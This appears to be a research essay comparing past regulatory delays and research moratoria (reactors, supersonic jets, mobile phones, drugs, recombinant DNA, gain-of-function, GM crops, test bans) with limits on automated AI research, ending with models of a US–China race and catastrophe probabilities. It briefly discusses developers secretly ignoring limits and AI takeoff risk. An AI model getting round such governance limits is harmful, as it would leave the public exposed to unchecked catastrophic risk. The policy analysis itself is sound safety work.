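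Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, found that indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the cost increase for one standard Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987. For the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, they traced about 30% of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 directly to safety staff and checks that slowed work on site. Much of the rest came from new designs and poor productivity. Workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of management problems such as missing materials and overcrowded work areas.

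The 30% estimate is probably too low for regulation as a whole, since some of the design changes also served safety and changing rules caused some of the confusion on site. It also covers a structure that made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost. But well-managed projects could cope with the rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the cost study, gives the example of St. Lucie-2 in Florida. It was one of the last reactors of that era, and it took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

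France and South Korea also required reactors to be safe, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without safety rules. In both countries a state-owned utility built the same design repeatedly, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from four main vendors. The comparison is better evidence that rules slow construction when they change midway through a project, especially in a fragmented industry.

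The effect on electricity supply came much later. American nuclear output more than doubled between the accident and 1990, because plants approved before 1977 were still opening. Output has been flat since about 2006.

The government has begun to relax the rules. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to speed up licensing. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The first major rule change under the order became final in October (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). The change lets companies support their applications with evidence from reactors that the energy or military departments have already tested.

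It is too early to see any effect on construction, and easier licensing may not restore the old pace of building. The only American reactors both started and finished this century, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites an Energy Department report that attributes part of the overrun to inexperienced workers, since the country had hardly built a reactor in thirty years. Construction of the second reactor went better than that of the first.

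### Supersonic flight

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, except with special permission for purposes such as research and testing. The agency wanted to protect people and property from sonic booms. But the ban limited speed rather than noise, so it applied even to aircraft with quiet booms. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to develop quieter designs for American domestic routes.

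No airline offers supersonic flights today, but the American ban on supersonic flight over land is only part of the reason. Congress had already stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. The British and French Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic, where the ban didn't apply, from 1976 to 2003, yet only 14 entered airline service and no manufacturer built a successor. The Soviet Union flew passengers at supersonic speed over its own land and gave up after seven months. High fuel costs and technical problems would have held the technology back even without the ban. The ban probably did most harm to later designs, which might have overcome those problems if their makers could have counted on the American domestic market.

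Reversing the ban has also been slow. An executive order of June 6, 2025 gave the FAA 180 days to repeal it, according to PolicyRisk's *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again*. The agency published a proposal on July 2, 2026, about seven months after the deadline. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) explains that the new rule would limit noise instead of speed. A boom's pressure at the ground could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Some manufacturers think they could meet this limit by flying at speeds and heights where the atmosphere bends the boom upward before it reaches the ground.

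The ban on supersonic overland flight was still in force in late August 2026. The executive order sets June 2027 as the date for final noise standards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The FAA says only that supersonic trips across the country may become a reality in the next decade.

### Mobile telephones

A cellular network reuses the same radio frequencies in many small areas, so it can serve far more people than earlier car telephone systems. In the United States, nobody could operate one until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allocated the frequencies. The FCC opened an inquiry in 1968, and the first commercial service began in Chicago in late 1983.

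Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, argues that cellular technology was ready by the early 1970s and blames the FCC for a delay of seven to ten years. AT&T, which had invented the system, wanted to be the only provider in each area, while its potential rivals wanted the FCC to keep it out. The agency changed its mind more than once before settling on two providers per area. It then planned hearings to choose between applicants for one of the two licenses, but these seemed likely to get stuck in legal disputes, so it encouraged the applicants to form partnerships instead. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, also finds that more than a decade passed between the first proposals and service, and attributes the delay to legal, regulatory and competitive pressures.

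To estimate the cost, Hausman compared prices and subscriber numbers in the thirty largest American metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993. A 10% higher price was associated with about 5% fewer subscribers. From this he calculated that customers would have paid between $24 billion and $50 billion a year more than they did. He then estimated what people lost in 1983 because the service had not already existed for ten years. The loss was $33.5 billion if prices had been 50% higher than in 1994, and $16.7 billion if demand had also been half as large. He put the cost of the whole delay at close to $100 billion. An earlier study, which Kwerel and Williams cite in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, put it at more than $86 billion.

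Two economists commented on Hausman's paper. Ariel Pakes disliked the demand model, which left out competing products, but found the lower estimates believable. Gregory Rosston, then at the FCC, thought an earlier start would have been worth less. The agency's 1974 and 1975 plans would have given each area a single monopoly provider. Handsets, which fell in price from $2,600 in 1983 to $250 in 1991, would also have been much more expensive. Assuming that prices would have been only 50% higher in the 1970s seems far too low.

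Other countries give a rough check on the length of the delay. Japan opened a cellular service in 1979 and the Nordic countries opened theirs in 1981, so the United States was two to four years behind. Hausman's longer estimate requires that American companies would have started well before anyone else. They might have, since the invention was American, but no other country's experience shows that a large cellular network was practical in 1973.

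Once licensing began, growth was much faster than the industry had expected. AT&T had predicted about a million subscribers by 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996. The delay therefore postponed adoption, but adoption was still fast once it began. Chips had kept improving during the delay, so the first customers got better equipment than they could have bought ten years earlier. This is similar to a pause on AI development during which compute keeps growing.

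### New drugs

Since 1938, American companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in several countries, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over testing in people. The new law also required companies to wait for the FDA's decision, whereas previously they could sell a drug if the agency raised no objection within sixty days. The average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

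The number of entirely new drugs fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He based the prediction on measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions, and attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the law.

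Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman's method counts the effects of other changes in the same period as effects of the law. Companies might have run out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide could have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious whatever the law required, and better science had made safety tests more expensive.

Their comparison was Britain, which had a strong drug industry and suffered directly from thalidomide but didn't require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. The table shows the number of new drugs that companies discovered and introduced in each country per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 prices.

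| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. An American law is unlikely to be the main cause of a decline that happened in both countries. The extra American decline, a factor of about two, is a better estimate of the law's effect.

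Grabowski and colleagues made the comparison more exact with the equation

log(N/E) = a₀ + a₁D + a₂T₁ + a₃T₂

where N is the number of new drugs, E is research spending about five years earlier, D is 0 before the law and 1 after it, and T₁ and T₂ are time trends before and after 1960. They set a₃ to match Britain's decline of about 15% a year. The remaining effect of the law, a₁, was −0.85, so the law multiplied the cost of each new drug by e^0.85, or 2.3. Their other versions gave factors as low as 1.8. Even the low figure accounts for more than a third of the total increase in costs over the decade.

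The estimate is uncertain because the table includes only two years of American figures from before the law, and the equation assumes that American research would otherwise have followed the British trend. British regulation also became somewhat stricter in 1963, and British companies had to meet the American rules to sell in the United States. Both would make the true effect of the American law larger than the estimate. After Britain began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1971, its productivity fell 58% from the previous period, compared with 26% in the United States, which supports the view that such rules slow drug development.

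Peltzman found that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law, while the share of drug sales from recently introduced drugs fell from 20% to 5.5%. These findings are evidence against the claim by the FDA's defenders that the law had mostly kept out useless drugs, and they make a persuasive case that it slowed progress. But the comparison with Britain suggests that the law caused only part of the decline Peltzman attributed to it.

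The government later relaxed some drug rules. According to *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 increased competition and lowered prices but somewhat discouraged innovation. Faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had exceptionally large benefits. But the vaccines also had enormous public funding, so their speed doesn't show what faster approval alone would have done.

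### Conditions that gave the rules their force

The four technologies have several features in common, although long-lived capital matters less for drugs than for the others.

| Condition | Reactors | Supersonic airliners | Mobile telephones | New drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Four main vendors | A handful of manufacturers | Two providers per area | Fifteen companies did about 80% of US research |
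| Visible activity | Construction sites | Sonic booms | Radio signals | Human trials and sales |
| Long-lived capital | Plants that run for 60–80 years | Airliners that fly for decades | Towers and switches | Mostly research spending |
| Need for permission | To build and to run | To fly faster than sound | To use radio frequencies | To test on people and to sell |
| Weak foreign competition | Utilities buy most power locally | The ban also covers foreign aircraft | Foreign providers need US frequencies | Imports need the same approval |

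Frontier AI has few producers for now, and a regulator could closely watch the small number of American companies capable of beginning a takeoff. The number of such companies could grow quickly if the necessary methods spread or became cheap.

AI data centers are about as visible as nuclear reactors, since satellites can show their cooling equipment. Caps on total chips therefore have much in common with reactor licensing. But satellites can't show whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to do research, so limits on the share of chips used for research, or on which models may do research, depend on inspectors inside the company.

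Reactor rules were especially powerful because a utility had to spend money for years before it sold any electricity. Each new requirement could add years of interest, and the fear of further requirements discouraged new orders. AI companies also invest huge sums, but a training run takes only about three months, so a change of rules would interrupt much less work. AI regulators would have a different advantage, because developers rely on recently added compute. If compute doubles every six months, a one-year freeze on new chips would leave a developer with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had.

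The most important difference is probably that in all four cases the activity was illegal until an agency allowed it, so the agency's indecision was enough to hold the technology back. The FCC delayed mobile telephones for years without ever deciding that the country should wait. American AI companies can train a model and use it for research without a license, so a regulator's indecision lets them go ahead. A law that barred companies from using a new model for research until a regulator approved it would reverse this, as the 1962 law did for drugs. But if companies could go ahead automatically after sixty days, the law would guarantee at most a sixty-day delay.

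Foreign competition is a greater problem for American rules on AI than it was for those on nuclear power, drugs and cellular service. Foreign companies had to follow the earlier rules to serve American customers, though they could still make progress at home. China now produces 62% as much nuclear electricity as the United States. After 1962, American drug companies increasingly introduced their discoveries in Britain first. Hausman thinks the FCC would have delayed even longer if other countries hadn't started cellular services. But Americans can use foreign AI models over the internet, and an AI takeoff abroad would affect them even if they never used its models. An American rule can therefore set the pace of a takeoff only while American developers are well ahead or other countries adopt similar limits.

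### A technology that speeds up its own development

Three of the four rules mainly controlled use or sale. This slowed development because companies needed customers to justify the expense. A supersonic airliner that nobody may fly is useless to its manufacturer, and a reactor can't design a better reactor. But an AI company can use an unsold model for research, so a rule that only keeps AI products off the market would slow development less than such a rule slowed drugs or airliners.

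AI companies could also recover faster than reactor builders once a rule ends. American builders lost much of their skill during the long gap in reactor construction. An AI company that stopped research would keep its code and its best models, and the models could help it restart. The slow recovery of nuclear construction is therefore weak evidence that AI progress would recover slowly after a pause.

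Rules that increase the research effort needed for each advance would still slow a takeoff, but less than proportionally. Suppose a rule doubled that effort, about the effect Grabowski and colleagues found for drugs. In Gan's calibration, an 18-month takeoff would then last 26.6 months rather than 36, because compute would keep growing during the delay. The time spent in the second half of the capability range would rise from 2.9 months to 3.6.

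Even that delay would occur only if the burden stayed the same throughout the takeoff. Much of the added cost of American reactors went to engineering, supervision and documentation, and AI could do much of the equivalent work at an AI company. Requirements that are mainly paperwork would then slow research less as the models improved. Fixed waiting periods, limits on compute and decisions reserved for people would lose less of their effect, because better models would not automatically make them quicker or cheaper to satisfy.

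## Research moratoria and treaties in other fields

The rules on reactors, airliners, telephones and drugs mostly governed products. Scientists and governments have also restricted research itself, and countries have agreed to give up certain activities. Limits on automated AI research would be more like these measures. Some stopped the activity they targeted, but others moved it elsewhere or changed its form.

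| Measure | Who could enforce it | Time in force | Main effect on the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Nobody | Seven months, 1974–75 | Stopped two kinds of experiment |
| US pause on gain-of-function research | Federal agencies, through grants | Three years, 2014–17 | Stopped some projects and changed others |
| European halt on modified crops | EU governments | Over five years, 1998–2004 | Stopped approvals and moved research abroad |
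| Restraint on editing the human germline | National authorities | Since 2015, with older bans in some countries | Kept work in the laboratory, with one known breach |
| Montreal Protocol | Member countries, partly through trade | Since 1989 | Replaced the banned chemicals with others |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | The countries that signed | Since 1963 | Moved nuclear tests underground |

### Recombinant DNA

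Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, telephoned Berg to object, and Mertz dropped the plan. In 1973, researchers from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco cloned frog genes in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes that experiment as a catalyst for the recombinant DNA moratorium, because it suggested that people could clone almost any gene, including dangerous ones.

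In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists observed it universally. Berg and Singer helped organize the effort, so they aren't neutral witnesses, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account.

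The moratorium ended in February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed, over some objections, to resume the research under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the guidelines in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of physical protection, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. The NIH could still enforce its guidelines by withholding money, since it funded the vast majority of the work.

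The harder fight over recombinant DNA research came after the moratorium. Fredrickson (1991), who ran the NIH when it wrote the research guidelines, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* half a decade of hearings, draft laws and attempts to win court orders against the research. The agency relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, and *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how it exempted some experiments in the late 1970s and early 1980s. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and high school students were doing some of them.

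Commercial work continued throughout. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in April 1976. In early 1977, a UCSF researcher trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues kept working with the clones after discovering the breach and later destroyed them. Genentech bypassed the guidelines by building its insulin gene chemically, as Yi recounts, so the guidelines changed how the company did the work but did not stop it.

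The National Library of Medicine concludes that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly. Useful products took longer than scientists had predicted in 1975, but Berg and Singer attribute that to experiments that proved harder than expected. Neither account measures the delay, and the effect of a seven-month pause would be hard to detect in a field changing so fast. The case is good evidence that a small group of scientists can stop specific experiments quickly and without a law, but weak evidence about longer or broader halts, because the signatories asked for little and promised an early meeting to reconsider.

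### Gain-of-function research

In policy debates, gain-of-function research usually means making a virus more dangerous or more contagious to study it. The controversy began in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes two attempts to stop such work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. The US government announced the second pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1.

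The 2014 pause withheld federal money from projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* also encouraged researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that the NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. Of those projects, seven later received exemptions, according to a shorter briefing from the Congressional Research Service (2025). (Discover magazine put the number of paused studies at 21.)

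The NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, once the health department had a process for reviewing such research. Two of the paused projects went through that process, and ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the health department's record, shows that they didn't receive funding until 2019. The pause lasted just over three years, but it delayed these experiments by more than four years.

Cutting off money can shrink a laboratory quickly. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) found that laboratories affected by ordinary delays in renewing NIH grants cut their spending by half over fifteen months, mainly by paying employees less. The gain-of-function pause was less disruptive, at least for the two projects that later resumed, because the researchers could spend the same grants on other work. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the 2011 experiments, spent part of the pause identifying mutations that help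 bird flu copy itself in mammalian cells, using a system without live virus. When the pause ended, he told CIDRAP that his team would propose testing those mutations in the virus itself (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

Kawaoka had thus accumulated a few untested ideas, as AI researchers might during a pause on training. But no surge of approved experiments followed. The health department reviewed only four projects in the next seven years. It approved the two that had been paused, with changes, and refused to fund the risky parts of the other two.

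Some work may have escaped review. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens, far more than four reviews would suggest. Either they misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the research. The definition left a lot of room for judgment. During the pause, the NIH funded experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. It decided that the pause didn't cover them, provided that work stopped if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Regulators deciding which projects count as automated AI research would face similar disputes.

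The pause also did not cover research without federal funding. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. Other countries were also free to continue. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on adding or removing functions in pathogens, and only about half had an author with an American affiliation. This count shows that the field is international, but it includes much more than the kinds of experiments that were paused, so it doesn't measure how much dangerous work moved abroad.

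A stricter American policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. It ends federal support for gain-of-function research the government considers dangerous, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy still doesn't cover private research, although officials will look at ways to extend it.

### Modified crops in Europe

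European governments halted approvals of genetically modified crops, though they never passed a ban. Companies needed EU approval to sell a new crop, and none received it after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a modified sweet corn. The United States, Canada and Argentina had challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

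Companies could still apply to test crops in open fields during the halt, but applications fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, partly because companies had little reason to test crops they couldn't sell. Hostile shoppers and activists who destroyed test plots probably also contributed.

Field research in Europe never returned to its earlier level. The only genetically modified crop that European farmers now grow commercially is an insect-resistant corn approved in 1998, and most of it is in Spain. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. American farmers, meanwhile, adopted modified varieties for more than 90% of their corn and soybeans. The halt slowed the technology in Europe and shifted development to other countries. This is one of the few cases with a good comparison, because adoption elsewhere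 shows that farmers there wanted the technology.

### Editing the human germline

Editing the human germline means changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in a way that later generations inherit. In 2015, as Chinese researchers edited human embryos that could not develop into babies, scientists called for a halt to using the method in pregnancies. *Trust in Science*, published in 2017, compares this with the 1974 call for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. In both cases, informal discussions led to a letter in a journal and then to a large conference. But germline editing also faced legal barriers. Many countries already banned it, and since late 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos.

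The restraint applied mainly to births, and several countries continued to allow laboratory research on embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Other scientists condemned the work, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Nobody else announced such a birth in the next several years.

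The restraint on germline editing mostly worked to slow its spread, with only one violation in years of easy access to the tools. But it failed to prevent the first edited births, because one small team was enough to break it, and most of the world found out only afterward. Whether a similar failure would matter for AI depends on what the violator could do next. He Jiankui's experiment didn't help anyone edit the next embryo much faster, whereas an AI developer that secretly ignored a limit could use each new model to build a better one.

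### Ozone and nuclear tests

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required industrialized countries to halve their use by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poor ones pay for the change. Every country eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

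Under the Montreal Protocol, people kept using refrigeration because manufacturers switched to other chemicals. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut those as well. The treaty therefore ended the use of particular substances while the industry that depended on them kept growing. It also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the reports. Air samples can reveal a hidden factory, but no similar measurement can show how a developer uses its AI models.

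The history of nuclear testing includes both a pause and a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no binding agreement, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later. These are the approximate numbers of American and Soviet tests:

| Year | Tests |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 48 |
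| 1958 | 111 |
| 1959 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 |
| 1961 | 69 |
| 1962 | 175 |

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Such tests could be detected from a distance by aircraft and other means. The negotiators left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

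The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which the public feared most, but did much less to slow the development of weapons. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests came after the treaty, nearly all of them underground, and both countries kept designing new warheads. For AI, the closest parallel is a cap on the size of a single training run, which developers could obey while shifting their effort to algorithms and smaller experiments. Both limits cover the part of the activity that outsiders can most easily detect.

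### Rebound after restraint

The clearest evidence of a rebound comes from the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in about two months in the fall of 1961, so it must have prepared many of them while the moratorium was still in force. In 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than in any earlier year.

It is less clear that the two countries made up for all the tests they had missed. They carried out 244 tests from 1959 to 1962. They would have carried out 192 at the 1957 rate and 444 at the 1958 rate. The 1958 rate was unusually high because both countries rushed to test before the moratorium began. The arms race was also getting worse in 1961, so some of the later increase might have happened without the moratorium.

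Geoengineering, in particular spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, is another possible example. Climate scientists avoided the subject for decades. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. But the increase started from very few papers, and scientists were still running almost no outdoor experiments.

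The other cases suggest that research doesn't catch up after a pause. Recombinant DNA research grew enormously after Asilomar, but the field was new and would have grown without a moratorium, so its later growth doesn't show that researchers made up the lost time. Gain-of-function research resumed slowly because a review process replaced the pause, and European crop research hardly resumed at all.

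One possible explanation is that work rebounds when people keep the means to resume it. Both superpowers kept their weapons laboratories staffed and supplied during the moratorium. European crop developers closed projects or moved them, and no large organization was waiting to restart. A paused AI company would probably be more like the weapons laboratories, since it would keep its chips, models and researchers. Gain-of-function research suggests that replacing a pause with a review that lets projects resume one at a time could avoid a rebound. This explanation is only a guess, though, because there are so few cases.

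### The selection problem

Historical cases can mislead because people choose them knowing how events turned out. If most cases of successful restraint involve technologies that few people wanted, they show little about a technology that companies and governments want badly. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, argues that history offers a long list of candidates for technological restraint, but estimating how often restraint succeeds would also require a list of failures.

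The six measures here fit fairly well with the worry that restrictions last mainly when the restricted activity is easy to give up or replace. Gain-of-function research had few practitioners and no large market, and most parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead of editing them. CFCs had substitutes. Recombinant DNA was very valuable to science and business, and its moratorium lasted only seven months. Governments considered nuclear tests vital, so they moved them underground. Europe's restrictions on modified crops are the main exception, since the crops were profitable elsewhere, though Europe could import much of what it didn't grow.

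AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. CFCs, genetically modified crops and human genetic engineering are on a longer list of cases that the group hasn't investigated.

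The possible benefits in these cases were very large. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Review boards are cautious about such trials partly because people blame them if a volunteer dies but not if a delay leads to more deaths.

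These findings make it harder to dismiss every case of restraint as a technology that nobody wanted. But as AI Impacts itself acknowledges, their main weakness is that the benefits would have gone largely to society as a whole. A cooler climate doesn't pay the company that sprays the particles, and it isn't clear that a vaccine maker would have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. Those who could act may have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI developers can sell what they build, and investors have already bet enormous sums that they will, so the temptation is probably stronger for AI. The project also chose its cases because restraint had occurred, so the selection problem partly remains.

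Even when restraint occurs, a campaign or a rule may not have caused it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Efficacy of AI activism* points out a common mistake in estimating such effects. Suppose a technology had a 40% chance of being abandoned without protests, and it was abandoned after people protested. The mistake is to credit the protests with the other 60 percentage points, because abandonment wasn't certain even with them. If the protests raised the chance to 55%, their effect was 15 percentage points.

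Selection can also hide successes. If scientists drop an idea before anyone builds it, as Mertz did in 1971, their decision usually leaves no public record. A fair estimate would start with a list of technologies that looked promising and dangerous at some date, chosen without regard to what happened later, and follow each one. That would count both the abandoned ideas and the failed attempts at restraint.

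Even if AI governance succeeded by the standards of these cases, that might not be enough. AI Impacts notes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount in use, so a rule that prevented half the activity prevented roughly half the harm. If a single very capable AI system could endanger the whole world, a rule that stopped all but one developer might only delay the danger until that developer finished.

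## Rival countries, hidden projects and other ways around the rules

If a rule stops every developer but one, the remaining developer can still complete a takeoff. Critics of limits on AI expect there will always be one. They often make four claims together: development will move to countries without the rules, a rival such as China will overtake the country that slows down, secret projects will continue, and better algorithms will make any fixed threshold obsolete. Each claim could be partly true without defeating a slowdown. For example, if rules halve the leading developers' pace, a project outside the rules that starts behind them and advances at a tenth of their old pace will never catch up.

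### How long China would need to catch up

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The project presents no data for this judgment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months, roughly the length of the lead itself.

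Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows what the one-year estimate implies. A follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds capability at a speed a, whatever the leader does. Diffusion, meaning what it learns or copies from the leader, closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month, so it fades as the gap shrinks. If the leader halts when the gap is G, and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

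T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

months. At its speed just before the halt, the follower would have covered the gap in G/(a + δG) months. The two times are equal if there is no diffusion, and the first is longer if there is any. For a catch-up time of twelve months, diffusion must have supplied 94% of the follower's progress if the lead was four months, 80% if it was six and 58% if it was eight. Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, gives 81% for a six-month lead. These percentages follow from the one-year estimate, so they aren't evidence for it.

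Some evidence suggests that China depends heavily on American work. Chinese developers expected longer gaps between releases after American companies made distillation harder and Washington restricted overseas computing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that Chinese companies can also build on openly released American models trained on chips that China can't easily buy. China's own chip supply is small. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects a fall to 2.2% in 2027.

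*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with export rules, and relied on more efficient models and software. China also has many capable teams. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, counts 79 Chinese models and 68 American ones among the 164 frontier models released in 2025, though we can't tell from this count where the models' methods came from.

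Compute provides a separate check on the one-year estimate. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. Parrack's estimates of the compute gap between leading American and Chinese companies imply a pace of 53%. With that pace and a six-month lead, Gan's model gives a catch-up time of about seven months instead of twelve. The one-year estimate therefore holds only if Chinese companies are much worse at independent research than their chips suggest. They might be, since copying is easier than discovery, but they could move people and chips to original work once they had less to copy. Anything from about seven months to a year seems compatible with the evidence.

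### How slowly the leader can go

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead for much longer. The follower no longer gains from diffusion once it catches up, so the leader stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research would at the same capability. The next table shows what share of its compute the leader must devote to capability research to guarantee that it stays ahead, and how long its takeoff would last.

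| Follower's own research, relative to the leader at full speed | Research share that keeps the lead | Length of the leader's takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (Gan's calibration) | 0.86% | 47 months |
| 53% (from Parrack's compute estimates) | 14% | 26 months |

The AI Futures Project's compute floors, which leave 5% for capability research, would keep the leader ahead in the first case, but in the second the follower would overtake in under fifteen months. A near-halt that leaves 0.06% of compute for capability research would suit three American labs with no foreign rival, but even in the first case it would lose the lead after about 13.6 months.

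A country can also make the world less safe while keeping its lead. Gan simulates a follower that develops at full speed, does half as much safety research as the leader, and can cause a catastrophe with its own models. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under two assumptions about what happens once one country completes its takeoff.

| Rule in the leading country | If the first to finish ends the danger from both | Part of that from the follower | If the follower's takeoff continues |
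|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Twelve-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Floors (5% capability research, 25% safety) | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |

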